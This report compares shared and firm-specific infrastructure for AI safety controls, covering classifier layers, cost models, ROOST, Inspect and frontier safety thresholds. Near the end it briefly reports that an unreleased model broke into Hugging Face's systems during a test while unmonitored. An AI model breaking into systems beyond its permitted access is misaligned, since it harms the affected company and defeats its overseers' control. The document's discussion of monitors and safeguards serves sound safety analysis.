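# Shared versus firm-specific infrastructure for AI safety controls and assurance

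## What AI safety controls are and which parts can be shared

AI safety controls are measures that companies put around AI systems to prevent, detect or limit harm. Examples include filters that stop a chatbot from helping someone make a weapon, monitors that track what an AI agent does on a computer, sandboxes (sealed environments that keep the agent away from real systems), and rules about which customers may use a model. AI assurance is the work of showing other people, with evidence, that controls exist and do what the company claims. The companies that develop the most capable models each do both kinds of work, and the banks, hospitals and software firms that deploy those models add their own controls. Much of this work overlaps. Whether firms could build part of a control once and share it, or each has reason to keep that part to itself, depends on what the control consists of.

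### Control and assurance

The term "control" comes from risk management, where the international standard ISO 31000 defines it as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". The definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways' entry *Control* reproduces, covers any process, policy, device or practice, so it includes staff rules as well as software. According to a note to the definition, controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect, which is why assurance exists as a separate job.

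AI researchers also use the word "control" more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. A rule about who may open an account would hardly meet that definition, but it is a control in the risk-management sense, which is more suitable for comparing firms.

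BCS, the British professional body for computing, defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy, safe, secure and working as intended (*Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*). According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), this work can be done by a system's developer, the firm that deploys it or an independent provider. Forms of assurance include audits, which are formal reviews against a standard or policy, and published test results.

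### Kinds of control

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, groups its members' safeguards against severe harms into five kinds. Developers can limit what a model knows, for example by filtering weapons-related text out of its training data. They can shape how it behaves, mostly by training it on examples of refusals and rewarding the answers that people or other AI systems prefer. They can scan requests and answers with detection software and act on what it flags, from blocking a reply to calling in a human reviewer. They can restrict access through identity checks, staged releases and limits on the tools a model may use. And they can help others defend themselves by giving governments and civil society information and defensive tools.

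None of these controls works perfectly. Bengio and colleagues list seventeen technical safeguards and give a limitation for each. For example, content filters need extra computing power, and human overseers can trust the machine too readily. Developers therefore layer several safeguards, a strategy called defence in depth.

A firm that rents a model over the internet cannot filter the training data or retrain the model, so its controls instead determine which staff may use the model, which databases it may open, when a person must approve an action, and what the logs record. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) covers 18 domains of such controls, from audit to the management of staff devices. Its companion volume, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), covers the same domains for developers.

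Some controls have both shared and firm-specific parts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes a monitoring system for business users of its Claude models. Serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so detecting it requires keeping records for some time. Many regulated customers found it difficult to use a model whose developer kept those records. Under the new design, Anthropic runs the detection software, while customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. The customers' staff review what the software flags.

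### One classifier in six layers

A classifier is a program that sorts what it receives into categories, as a spam filter sorts email. Several developers run classifiers to catch requests for help with biological weapons, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one. Anthropic's assessments had shown that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. Smaller AI systems therefore check every user request, according to Anthropic's help pages, and when one of them flags a request, Claude Opus 5, a capable model that is weaker at biology, answers instead. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, and then refined it over several weeks. The August 2026 version cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.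 Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier.

The work behind such a classifier separates into six layers. The first is threat information: which requests matter for building a weapon, which look alarming but belong to routine science, and who is likely to try. Very little of this depends on whose model receives the request, and firms already get some of it from outside. Anthropic pays vendors to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials and signs that someone has bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how its staff also compare outside threat data with patterns in the company's own traffic.

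Requirements turn that knowledge into rules about what the classifier must block and what it must allow. Anthropic writes these rules as a "constitution" and develops the training data from it. The rules are hard to write because dangerous and useful biology share materials and methods. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe in detail the benign uses the classifier should allow, and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. Developers' safety frameworks, the published policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards, determine when a model needs such a classifier.

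The next part is testing the classifier, using requests with known right answers and people who try to get past it. The tests produce at least two numbers, the share of harmful requests the classifier catches and the share of harmless requests it wrongly stops. It is easy to improve either number by letting the other get worse, so outsiders learn little from a firm that publishes only one.

The software layer is the classifier itself and the code that connects it to the model. How a firm builds it decides whether anyone else could use it. The Frontier Model Forum describes three methods:

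- A firm can give a general language model written instructions to judge each request. This is quick to set up, but slow and expensive to run over heavy traffic.
- It can train a dedicated classifier model, which takes longer to develop and costs less per request.
- It can train a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the main model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer). A probe adds almost no delay.

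Instructions and dedicated classifiers work on text, so firms can share them. Google and Meta have openly released the classifiers ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, respectively, and adopters can change Llama Guard's list of harms. Probes generally need retraining for each new version of a model, so one developer's probe is of no direct use to another.

Other parts are settings that fit the control to one firm's model and users. In the biology classifier, these include the safety margin, a band of very probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution, and the fallback, which works only if the firm has a suitable weaker model. Settings can differ even within one company. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, one on general release and the other open only to vetted users.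 Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement, with life-science researchers applying for the advanced biology capabilities through a verification programme.

The last layer, which provides assurance, is evidence for outsiders. It includes test results, descriptions and outside assessments that let a customer, regulator or auditor judge a control they did not build. Because the same model may have different safeguards for different customers, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* asks developers to report on each major deployment separately. Developers' reporting has been uneven. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on an earlier generation of models, OpenAI and Anthropic outlined their biological safeguards reasonably well and gave decent evidence that they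 were robust. Google DeepMind also used classifiers, but its report contained almost no information about them.

### Degrees of sharing

Firms can share each of these layers to different degrees. A layer can be public, like Llama Guard or the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue, or open only to members, like the confidential exchange of safety information within the Frontier Model Forum. Several firms can buy it from the same supplier, such as a threat intelligence vendor, which has good reason to sell to more than one developer. Two firms can also make an agreement with each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal evaluations on the other's public models, partly to demonstrate how such companies can work together on safety and alignment, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Each firm's models got an outside check, and neither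 firm had to hand over its tests. Finally, a firm can keep a layer private.

A firm can share some layers of a control and keep others firm-specific. Anthropic did so with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile.

| Layer | In the nuclear classifier | Degree of sharing |
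|---|---|---|
| Threat information | A list of risk indicators that the NNSA drew up after a year of testing Claude | Agreed between two parties |
| Requirements | The line between weapons work and talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy | Agreed between two parties |
| Tests | Hundreds of artificial prompts, which Anthropic generated from NNSA examples | Agreed between two parties |
| Software | The classifier that Anthropic's teams made from the list | Run by Anthropic; approach promised to the Frontier Model Forum |
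| Settings | The portion of Claude traffic it covers, and a second step that reviews flagged conversations together | Private |
| Evidence | Headline accuracy figures | Public |

The NNSA could not release classified material and Anthropic could not release its users' conversations, but both could look at the artificial prompts.

The results also show why the settings layer is hard to share. In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since every error was a miss, these figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were weapons-related (a 3.8% overall error rate divided by a 5.2% miss rate). In real traffic, nuclear conversations of any kind are rare. Once the classifier was running on Claude, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, and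 the second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, cleared them. Another developer could reuse the indicators and test prompts unchanged, but it would still have to find out what its own users talk about.

### Who builds controls today

The developer does most of the work on a control like the biology classifier in-house. Anthropic's Safeguards team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. They write the usage policy, help shape the model's training, test the model before release and watch for misuse afterwards.

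Government institutes mostly test what developers have built. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have examined safeguards at more than one company. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with materially improving the security of its systems, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* reports that their work, including on biological misuse, led to concrete improvements. Competing companies therefore already share these two testers while keeping their classifiers separate.

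Non-profits contribute evaluations, research and common specifications. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation launched the Appia Foundation to write public criteria for assessing AI systems, with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first members (Linux Foundation, 2026). Under Appia's design, firms that build on a model could reuse the developer's evidence instead of assessing the whole system from scratch.

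Vendors sell the rest. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Independent assurance firms made up a relatively small part of that market. They complain that they cannot get enough information about the systems they assess, partly because clients worry about commercial confidentiality.

### Two claims about building separately

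Advocates of shared infrastructure make two claims. The first is that building separately costs more, because several firms pay to produce what one of them could have produced for all. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists avoiding redundant work among the benefits of cooperation, and Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, expects common criteria to lower operational costs. Neither estimates the saving. Some duplication is easy to find, though. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that OpenAI had introduced a policy similar to Anthropic's customer-held monitoring records only a month earlier.

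The second claim is that when firms build controls separately, they end up with different requirements, different tests and classifiers that work differently, so outsiders cannot compare them. GovAI finds no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards are effective or how they compare across models. Either claim could hold for one layer and fail for another. For example, the claims may apply differently to five firms that each compile the same list of threats than to five firms that each tune a threshold to their own users.

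Four reasons count on the other side:

- **Competitive advantage.** A firm that pays for a better safeguard may want to keep the benefit. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the *Singapore Consensus*, call research on managing AI's risks an area of mutual interest for competitors, but only "outside areas of sensitive intellectual property".
- **Protection of methods.** Details that help other defenders may also help attackers.
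- **Fit.** Developers differ in their products, users and technical constraints, and a control that suits one may suit another badly.
- **Independence of failures.** Defence in depth assumes that when one safeguard misses a case, another will catch it, and firms that all rely on the same component may all miss the same case.

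## Does separate development multiply the cost?

Five firms that each build the same safety tool pay for it five times. A shared tool has costs of its own, though. Someone has to write a version that suits every firm, run the project and settle arguments about it, and each firm still has to connect the result to its own systems. Sharing is cheaper in total only if

*nF* > *F′* + *G* + Σ*cᵢ*

where *n* is the number of firms, *F* the cost of one private tool, *F′* the cost of a general tool, *G* the cost of coordination, and *cᵢ* what firm *i* spends on integration.

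Suppose, for illustration, that a private tool costs 10 and a shared, general one costs 16, plus 6 for coordination and 3 per firm for integration. Five firms would pay a total of 50 to build separately and 37 to share. Two firms would pay 20 to build separately and 28 to share.

| Firms | Building separately | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 30 | 31 |
| 4 | 40 | 34 |
| 5 | 50 | 37 |
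| 10 | 100 | 52 |

When all firms have the same costs, sharing is cheaper once *n* exceeds (*F′* + *G*) / (*F* − *c*), which here is 22/7, so at least four firms are needed. If integration costs a firm as much as building its own tool, sharing is never cheaper, however many firms join.

A general tool usually costs more than a private one because it has to suit users its developers don't know. Rao's *Building Safety Infrastructure in the Open* describes this at ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software for online platforms. Adopters want to keep their existing databases, so the software must work with many kinds, including slow ones. Outside contributors prefer widely known programming languages, which are often not the fastest. Small teams may have no engineer on call, so they need software that is simple to run, and simpler systems handle less traffic or do less.

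The condition covers fixed costs, which a firm pays regardless of its traffic: writing the software, collecting threat information, building a test set and keeping them up to date. Running costs grow with use, because a classifier uses computing power on every request it checks. The firm pays for that power whether it wrote the classifier or downloaded it. If each of the five firms also spends 8 a year on computing, the first-year totals rise to 90 and 77, and the saving falls from 26% to 14%.

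Sharing can raise running costs. Firms can exchange classifiers that work on text, but the cheapest kind to run, the linear probe, works only with the model it was trained on. If a shared classifier costs each firm 3 more a year to run than a private one, the five firms together pay an extra 15 a year, which exceeds their saving of 13 within the first year.

The number of firms matters as much as the costs. A handful of companies develop the most capable models, but thousands of banks and other firms deploy them, so the condition is much easier to meet among deployers.

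### Banks' common controls

The largest estimate of duplicated work comes from banking, and it is weak. Borella (2025) published it in *The Future of Compliance Will Be Built in the Open* while a programme manager at the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), the part of the Linux Foundation where banks, cloud companies and software vendors work on shared software and standards. Borella writes that a global bank has up to 15,000 to 20,000 active controls, that each bank organises them differently, and that each cloud provider has to match its services to every bank's version. Borella puts the waste at $15–30 billion a year if "even 5–10%" of the industry's compliance spending goes on this duplicated matching and on fragmented assurance.

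Both ends of that range imply total compliance spending of $300 billion. Borella assumes the 5–10% and offers no measurement to support it. Assuming 1% instead would give $3 billion. The estimate also covers all of a bank's controls, and those for AI are a small part of them. Even a correct figure would be gross, because the banks would have to spend some of the money on building and adopting the common version.

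The explanation of why separate development multiplies work is more convincing than the figure for how much. If five banks and three cloud companies work out a separate mapping for each pairing of bank and cloud company, they produce fifteen mappings. If each of the eight maps once to a common list, they produce eight. With two banks and two cloud companies, both methods take four mappings, so a common list saves no work.

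In June 2025, FINOS (2025) launched Common Controls for AI Services on this principle. BMO, Citi, Morgan Stanley, RBC, Bank of America, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services joined. FINOS promised baseline standards that work with any supplier's technology, governance frameworks reviewed by the participants, and automatic, real-time compliance checks. It modeled the project on its earlier Common Cloud Controls, which Citi contributed in 2023. By the time of the AI launch, the cloud project had released controls for private networks, databases and file storage, with several more in draft.

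FINOS has since delivered mostly guidance. Its AI Governance Framework, a separate catalogue on which the new controls build, reached version 1 that same month, with 34 documented risks and mitigations and mappings to seven outside documents, including the EU AI Act (Eberhardt, 2025, *AI Governance Framework v1 Released*). A second version, released in November 2025, added guidance on AI agents. Some common controls existed by October 2025, when Borella's article pointed readers to a set for generative AI services. The automatic checks are harder to find, and FINOS's *Defining Best Practices Around Cloud Security* describes the initiative as a project "to create" the standards and the checks. FINOS's announcements name many banks that help write the controls but none that has retired its own in exchange. The saving remains a forecast until a bank does so and reports what it spent on the change.

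Shared frameworks can also multiply. Banks in the United States have a second one, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which more than 100 financial institutions helped develop. It contains 230 control objectives, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's guide, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. A bank that wants to use both frameworks has to work out where they overlap, which a common list was meant to make unnecessary.

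### Safety tools for online platforms

Better evidence that firms build the same thing repeatedly comes from trust and safety, the work of keeping abuse, fraud and illegal material off online platforms. Platforms need software that scans posts, queues suspicious ones for human reviewers and records their decisions. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* (2025) describes engineers who built such tools at one company, often left them half-finished, and then started again at the next. Juliet Shen, who worked at Snap, Grindr and Google before becoming ROOST's head of product, heard the same complaint from most of the engineers and product managers ROOST interviewed. These accounts come from people who were setting up ROOST to solve the problem, but the details are specific. Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer, said that what Discord needed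 to build "had already been built by Snap, Reddit, and other companies", all of which kept their versions private.

Discord had to build its own tool because it lost a shared supplier, Smyte, a start-up that sold abuse detection as a service to several platforms. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase. The cost condition has no term for this risk, and a firm that depends on someone else's tool should add one. Open-source software reduces the risk, since adopters keep their copy of the code if the supplier disappears, though they then have to maintain it.

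ROOST launched at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 to build open-source versions of these tools. Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others provided its initial funding, which Platformer reported as $27 million and ROOST as $28 million. Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among the partners. ROOST shares only the software, and each platform still writes its own rules about what to allow.

ROOST was able to build on existing tools. According to *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025), Discord donated Osprey, a tool for investigating abuse and applying rules automatically, and ROOST acquired Coop, a system for human review, from Cove. OpenAI also released a safeguard model through ROOST. When somebody has already paid for a tool, *F′* falls to the cost of making it usable by others.

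Bluesky, a social network, replaced its own rules engine, AutoMod, with Osprey. AutoMod had no user interface, so an analyst who wanted to change a rule had to ask an engineer to change the code. Chang reports in *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* that Osprey handles over 45 million events a day and that the safety team now writes 22 rules a month, up from 13. To integrate Osprey, Bluesky's engineers connected it to the network's stream of posts, wrote functions for Bluesky's own enforcement actions, and built one component that packages the results and another that carries them out in Bluesky's moderation console. The cost of this work is *cᵢ* in the formula, but Chang doesn't report it.

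Chang does report a saving of about $70,000 a year on data storage, or roughly 70%, which implies an earlier bill of about $100,000. Sharing would not normally reduce a running cost like this. The new tool stored data more cheaply than the old mix of in-house code and outside vendors, and a better private tool could have done the same.

ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, from June 2026, gives a more dramatic figure. One adopter with tens of millions of users estimates that its annual spending on safety tools fell by about 95%. ROOST does not name the adopter or say what it used before. If the adopter had been paying a vendor's licence fee, the drop reflects the vendor's price more than the cost of building the tool again. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes the cost of the staff who now run the software.

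Adoption is still small relative to the funding. The listed users of ROOST's *Osprey* are Bluesky, Discord and Matrix.org, and those of its *Coop* are Kyodo, Notion and Musubi. Dividing $27 million among those six gives $4.5 million each. This overstates the cost per user, because the money also pays for other tools and later years, and some users of the free software may not be listed. But it shows that a project of this size needs many adopters before it saves money overall.

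Saving money is the wrong test for the smallest platforms. The condition assumes that every firm would otherwise have built the tool, but many would have gone without it. ROOST reports that small platforms often cannot afford commercial vendors and lack the engineers to build their own tools. Kyodo, a messaging platform, credits Coop with catching threats it had previously missed. When such a firm adopts a shared tool, total spending may rise slightly, but the firm gains a control it did not have before.

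### How Apollo Research gave up its own framework

The clearest case in AI safety is the evaluation framework, software that runs tests on a model, records the results and scores them. In May 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its framework, Inspect, as open source. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, had already built its own framework and run tens of thousands of test samples on it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the organisation switched to Inspect.

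Apollo saw four reasons to switch. Every testing team has to build secure sandboxes and run tests at scale, and pooling that work would avoid duplication. Sharing tests would also become easier. In earlier collaborations, Apollo had found it painful to rewrite its tests for a partner's framework. Engineers at different organisations could compare code and discuss methods in the same terms. Finally, Apollo believed in open-source tools and wanted to help build them.

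However, Apollo would lose control over basic design decisions. Its own framework prioritized type safety, in which the code declares the form of each piece of data so that errors show up early, and Inspect did not. A framework for everyone might be more complicated and harder to debug than one built only for Apollo's work. New features might come more slowly because outside maintainers have their own priorities. Moving the existing tests might take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

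Apollo then spent three months building and running tests in Inspect. It ran into problems but considered none of them a fundamental obstacle. The fear that features would be added slowly proved largely unfounded. Inspect's developers, led by JJ Allaire, often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and they added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Inspect already had things that Apollo's framework lacked, such as web browsing tools for the model under test. Apollo also expected Inspect to gain secure agent sandboxes and tools for looking inside models, which Apollo would have needed months to build alone. It decided to retire its framework and build all new tests in Inspect. The disagreement about type safety remained, and Apollo began discussing improvements with the Inspect team.

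Apollo weighed weeks of migration (its *cᵢ*) against months of future development (part of its *F*), but it didn't have to count *F′* because the British government had paid for the general tool. A free tool therefore looks cheaper to an adopter than it is overall, so one firm's switch doesn't prove that sharing is cheaper overall. In this case it probably is, because AISI needed a framework for its own work anyway and several organisations now use it. Apollo judged at the end of a trial that the switch would save more work than it took, and it has not published a later accounting.

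METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do by themselves, also moved to Inspect. *Vivaria* describes the platform METR had built for running tests and announces the transition, with less new development on the old software. METR still wrote its own open-source cloud platform on top of Inspect to run larger tests.

That extra layer is the subject of the Engineering Playbook, which AISI released on 18 June 2026. A framework alone does not let a team test a frontier model. Researchers also need somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit their calls to model providers, and computers to host models. According to AISI, every team that attempts serious evaluation develops much of this from scratch and rarely documents it. The Playbook divides the work into five parts:

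- **Evaluate** is the framework that runs the tests.
- **Isolate** covers containment, which should match the risk of the test.
- **Connect** sits between researchers and model providers, and lets an organisation audit calls and control costs.
- **Run** is the researcher's working platform, with its data and computing power.
- **Scale** covers the use of supercomputers to host the largest openly available models.

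AISI links to open-source code where it exists and otherwise describes its methods. A team can adopt one part or use the whole as a plan for its own platform. AISI's two years of work spare other teams many design decisions, but each team still has to pay to build whatever has no open-source code and to buy its own computing power.

### The cost of keeping a shared tool alive

Inspect's companion library, Inspect Evals, is a rare source of evidence on *G*. It collects ready-made tests that anyone can run in Inspect. In 2025, its maintainers at Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, applied for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. Manifund's *Inspect Evals* sets out the budget. The maintainers had asked AISI, their main funder, to pay for the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff, up from 1.5, but got 1.2. They sought $50,000 more to bring their budget for September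 to November to £90,000, or roughly £360,000 a year, enough for about three people.

They raised the money. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, gave $10,000 of the grant money he allocates on Manifund and commented that a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions. The users included AISI, its American counterpart and METR. Paying for three engineers would have been cheap for any of them compared with maintaining more than 90 tests alone, but none was obliged to pay. A shared tool can easily satisfy the cost condition and still run short of money, because each user saves the same amount whether or not it contributes.

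Because of the shortage, some users did not trust the library's versions of the tests and ran their own quality checks before relying on them. They had reason for doubt, since tests could crash, or could fail silently when a tool was badly configured. Several organisations that had stopped duplicating the code were therefore duplicating the checks.

By 2026 the library had grown to more than 120 evaluations, and the maintainers concluded that they could not sustain quality and compatibility in a single package. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes how, since 8 May 2026, authors have kept new tests in their own repositories and registered them centrally with a short file. An update to one test can no longer break another, and authors no longer wait for a long review. But the central team runs only minimal checks on what it lists, so users have to judge more for themselves.

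Coordination costs that grow with membership reduce the savings from sharing. If *G* starts at 6 and rises by 2 for each firm that joins, the five firms in the example pay 47 for the shared tool, against 50 for separate ones. Using a register cuts that growth by handing some of the work back to the people who write and use the tests.

### Parallel attempts at unsolved problems

Several teams working on the same problem are not always wasting money. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the economics of parallel research and development efforts*, Nelson (1961) warned that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". Nelson, an economist who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, illustrated the point with a fighter aircraft. Scherer (2011) revisits the example in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

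Each prototype costs $10 million and has a 40% chance of being a good design. Tests then reveal whether the design is good and needs another $50 million to complete, or poor and needs another $100 million. With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is 36%, so the expected cost falls to 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million. The expected time to completion also falls, from 58 months to 50.8. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three prototypes gives the lowest expected total cost.

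Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper option. The Air Force could build one prototype, test it, and start another only if the first proved poor. With up to three attempts in a row, the expected cost is $80.4 million, but the work takes 65.7 months. The benefit of parallel attempts is therefore mostly speed. That can be worth the extra money in safety, where people remain exposed until a control is finished.

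In Nelson's example, the Air Force sees every test result and completes only the best design. Two rival firms that keep their results private would each complete the design they started with, at an expected cost of $90 million per firm, or $180 million together. If they shared results and could both build the better design, their expected total cost would be 20 + 0.64 × 100 + 0.36 × 200 = $156 million. Secrecy therefore adds $24 million to their expected costs and lowers their chances of a good design. The argument for parallel research supports separate attempts with shared results, but it does not justify building everything in private.

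It also does not apply to every layer of a control. An earlier paper, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), found that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, when it is very uncertain which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. New ways of detecting that an AI agent is sabotaging its task fit that description, but a catalogue of known threats does not, and neither does a queue for human reviewers, because several companies already know how to build one.

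In the basic model, a second success is worthless because one is enough. Scherer adds that the case for parallel work is stronger when outcomes differ and additional ones have value. For example, two safeguard classifiers are worth more than two copies of the same one if they catch different attacks.

Evaluation frameworks may have followed Nelson's pattern without anyone planning it. AISI, Apollo and METR each built one before anyone knew what a good one should look like. Once they could compare them, Apollo and METR moved to Inspect, and Apollo brought its views on design with it. On this reading, the early duplication was justified because it helped them learn what worked, but continuing it for years afterwards would have been wasteful.

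### When agents write the code

All these calculations assume that software is expensive to write, but AI agents are making it cheaper. *Navigating AI-assisted and agentic engineering in critical safety software* (Elizabeth Bertucio and colleagues, April 2026) describes several high-profile cases in which AI labs and other teams used AI to rewrite existing open-source projects. These cases have led to the idea that firms will stop installing open-source software and will instead have a model write their own version, using the original as a reference.

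In two experiments, members of the ROOST community had agents build simplified prototypes of safety tools, using Coop and Osprey as references. The prototypes were written in different languages from the originals, and they worked and performed well. Bertucio and colleagues do not say what the experiments cost, so we don't know how much money a firm would save by using agents this way.

Suppose agents cut the cost of writing code by 80%, and the tool in the example consists entirely of code. A private version then costs 2, the general version 3.2 and each integration 0.6. Coordination between people still costs 6. Five firms now pay 10 to build separately and 12.2 to share, and sharing is cheaper only with at least seven firms. If the tool is a threat list or a set of test questions, and agents do nothing to make it cheaper, five firms still pay 50 to build separately and 37 to share.

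Real tools are somewhere in between, because code is only part of what a firm pays for. Bertucio and colleagues note that generating the first version is a very small part of running infrastructure like theirs successfully. Someone has to keep it reliable, fix what breaks and upgrade it. A firm whose private copy has drifted far from the shared version does that work alone and cannot easily adopt others' improvements. Agents can also do some of this upkeep, so its cost will probably fall too. But a mistake in a safety system can leave a vulnerable person unprotected, so somebody has to understand the code well enough to notice mistakes.

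Making code easier to produce also makes coordination harder. Open-source maintainers now receive large volumes of low-value, machine-written contributions, and some projects have banned AI contributions. ROOST accepts them if the contributor can explain the change and a human can review it. Reviewing is slow and falls on the few people who run the shared project.

Threat information gets cheaper more slowly than software. The list of nuclear risk indicators behind Anthropic's classifier came from a year of testing by an agency with classified knowledge, and faster programming would not have shortened that year much. Such lists also go out of date. Rao expects attackers who use AI to change their methods ever faster, so each firm that tracks threats alone will have to repeat the work more often.

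Checking remains expensive for a similar reason. A firm that generates its own classifier in a week still needs realistic examples and expert judgement to find out how many harmful requests it misses. Ten firms with ten different classifiers need ten sets of results, whereas one well-tested shared classifier needs one set plus a smaller check in each setting. The Appia Foundation's plan for reusing a developer's evidence is meant to achieve the same saving. In robotics, the *Open Source Safety Consortium* is publishing hazard analyses, tests and known gaps alongside its open-source components, so that the next team doesn't have to reconstruct them.

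In November 2026, ROOST began an independent study of how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material. The study will produce a practical guide to evaluating these tools. Few platforms could run such a comparison alone, because the law tightly restricts who may hold the images needed for the test.

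## Where firms' controls diverge and when it matters

Outsiders cannot compare two firms' separately built controls if the firms test them differently or disagree about terms and thresholds, so that one treats a request or model as dangerous and the other treats it as ordinary. Differences in the controls' software, underlying models or settings often do no harm.

### Two classifiers that each catch 95%

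Suppose two developers run biology classifiers like the one Anthropic built for Claude Fable 5, and each reports that its classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests. One developer counts a request as dangerous only if an answer would help an untrained person make a known pathogen. The other also counts requests whose answers would help an expert design a new one. The two figures measure different things, so a customer can't tell from them which classifier protects better.

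A shared definition would not solve the problem if firms' tests still differed. A classifier might catch 95% of harmful requests and flag 1% of harmless ones. If half of the test requests are harmful, 99% of the requests it flags are harmful (0.475 / 0.480). If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, as might happen in real traffic, a million requests contain 100 harmful ones, of which it catches 95, and 999,900 harmless ones, of which it flags 9,999. Less than 1% of the requests it flags are then harmful, so two firms could truthfully report 99% and about 1% for the same classifier.

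Next, suppose the two firms share both a definition and a set of test requests, but one uses a linear probe and the other a separate classifier model. Anyone can compare the results, and the difference in design does not disadvantage outsiders. Using different designs may also protect users, if the two designs miss different requests.

Differences in how controls work matter to people who have to connect to them. A bank that rents models from two developers may have to train its staff on two kinds of alert and two kinds of record. Differences also matter when two firms use the same name for controls that cover different things. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring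 on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A customer who knows only that a developer monitors its models does not know which models the monitoring leaves out.

### Thresholds for biological weapons

Developers state in their safety frameworks when they will strengthen their safeguards. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. The policies largely cover the same topics. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development.

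The policies agree less on definitions. In OpenAI's framework, a "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which would include a science graduate. Microsoft gives a science or engineering education as its example of a medium-skilled actor. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, bases its threshold on a person with only introductory biology experience. The names of the levels don't match either. A model that greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and use a known weapon reaches Microsoft's "critical" level. At OpenAI, a model that enables novices to create known biological threats reaches "High", and "Critical" begins with novel threats or with a model that can complete the whole process without people.

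Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their policies since METR's comparison, and OpenAI now has two policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, while its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains its own policy. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. The table compares both with the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the 17 April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

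| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger safeguards | The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | The model gives actors with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
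| Baseline for measuring the help | None stated at this level | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Other level | Higher: the model can stand in for scarce world-leading experts in developing novel weapons | Higher: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process itself | Lower: the help creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
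| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | The "appropriate governance function" |
| What outsiders can read | A risk report every three to six months | A safety report ("system card") for new models | A safety and security report for a major new model |

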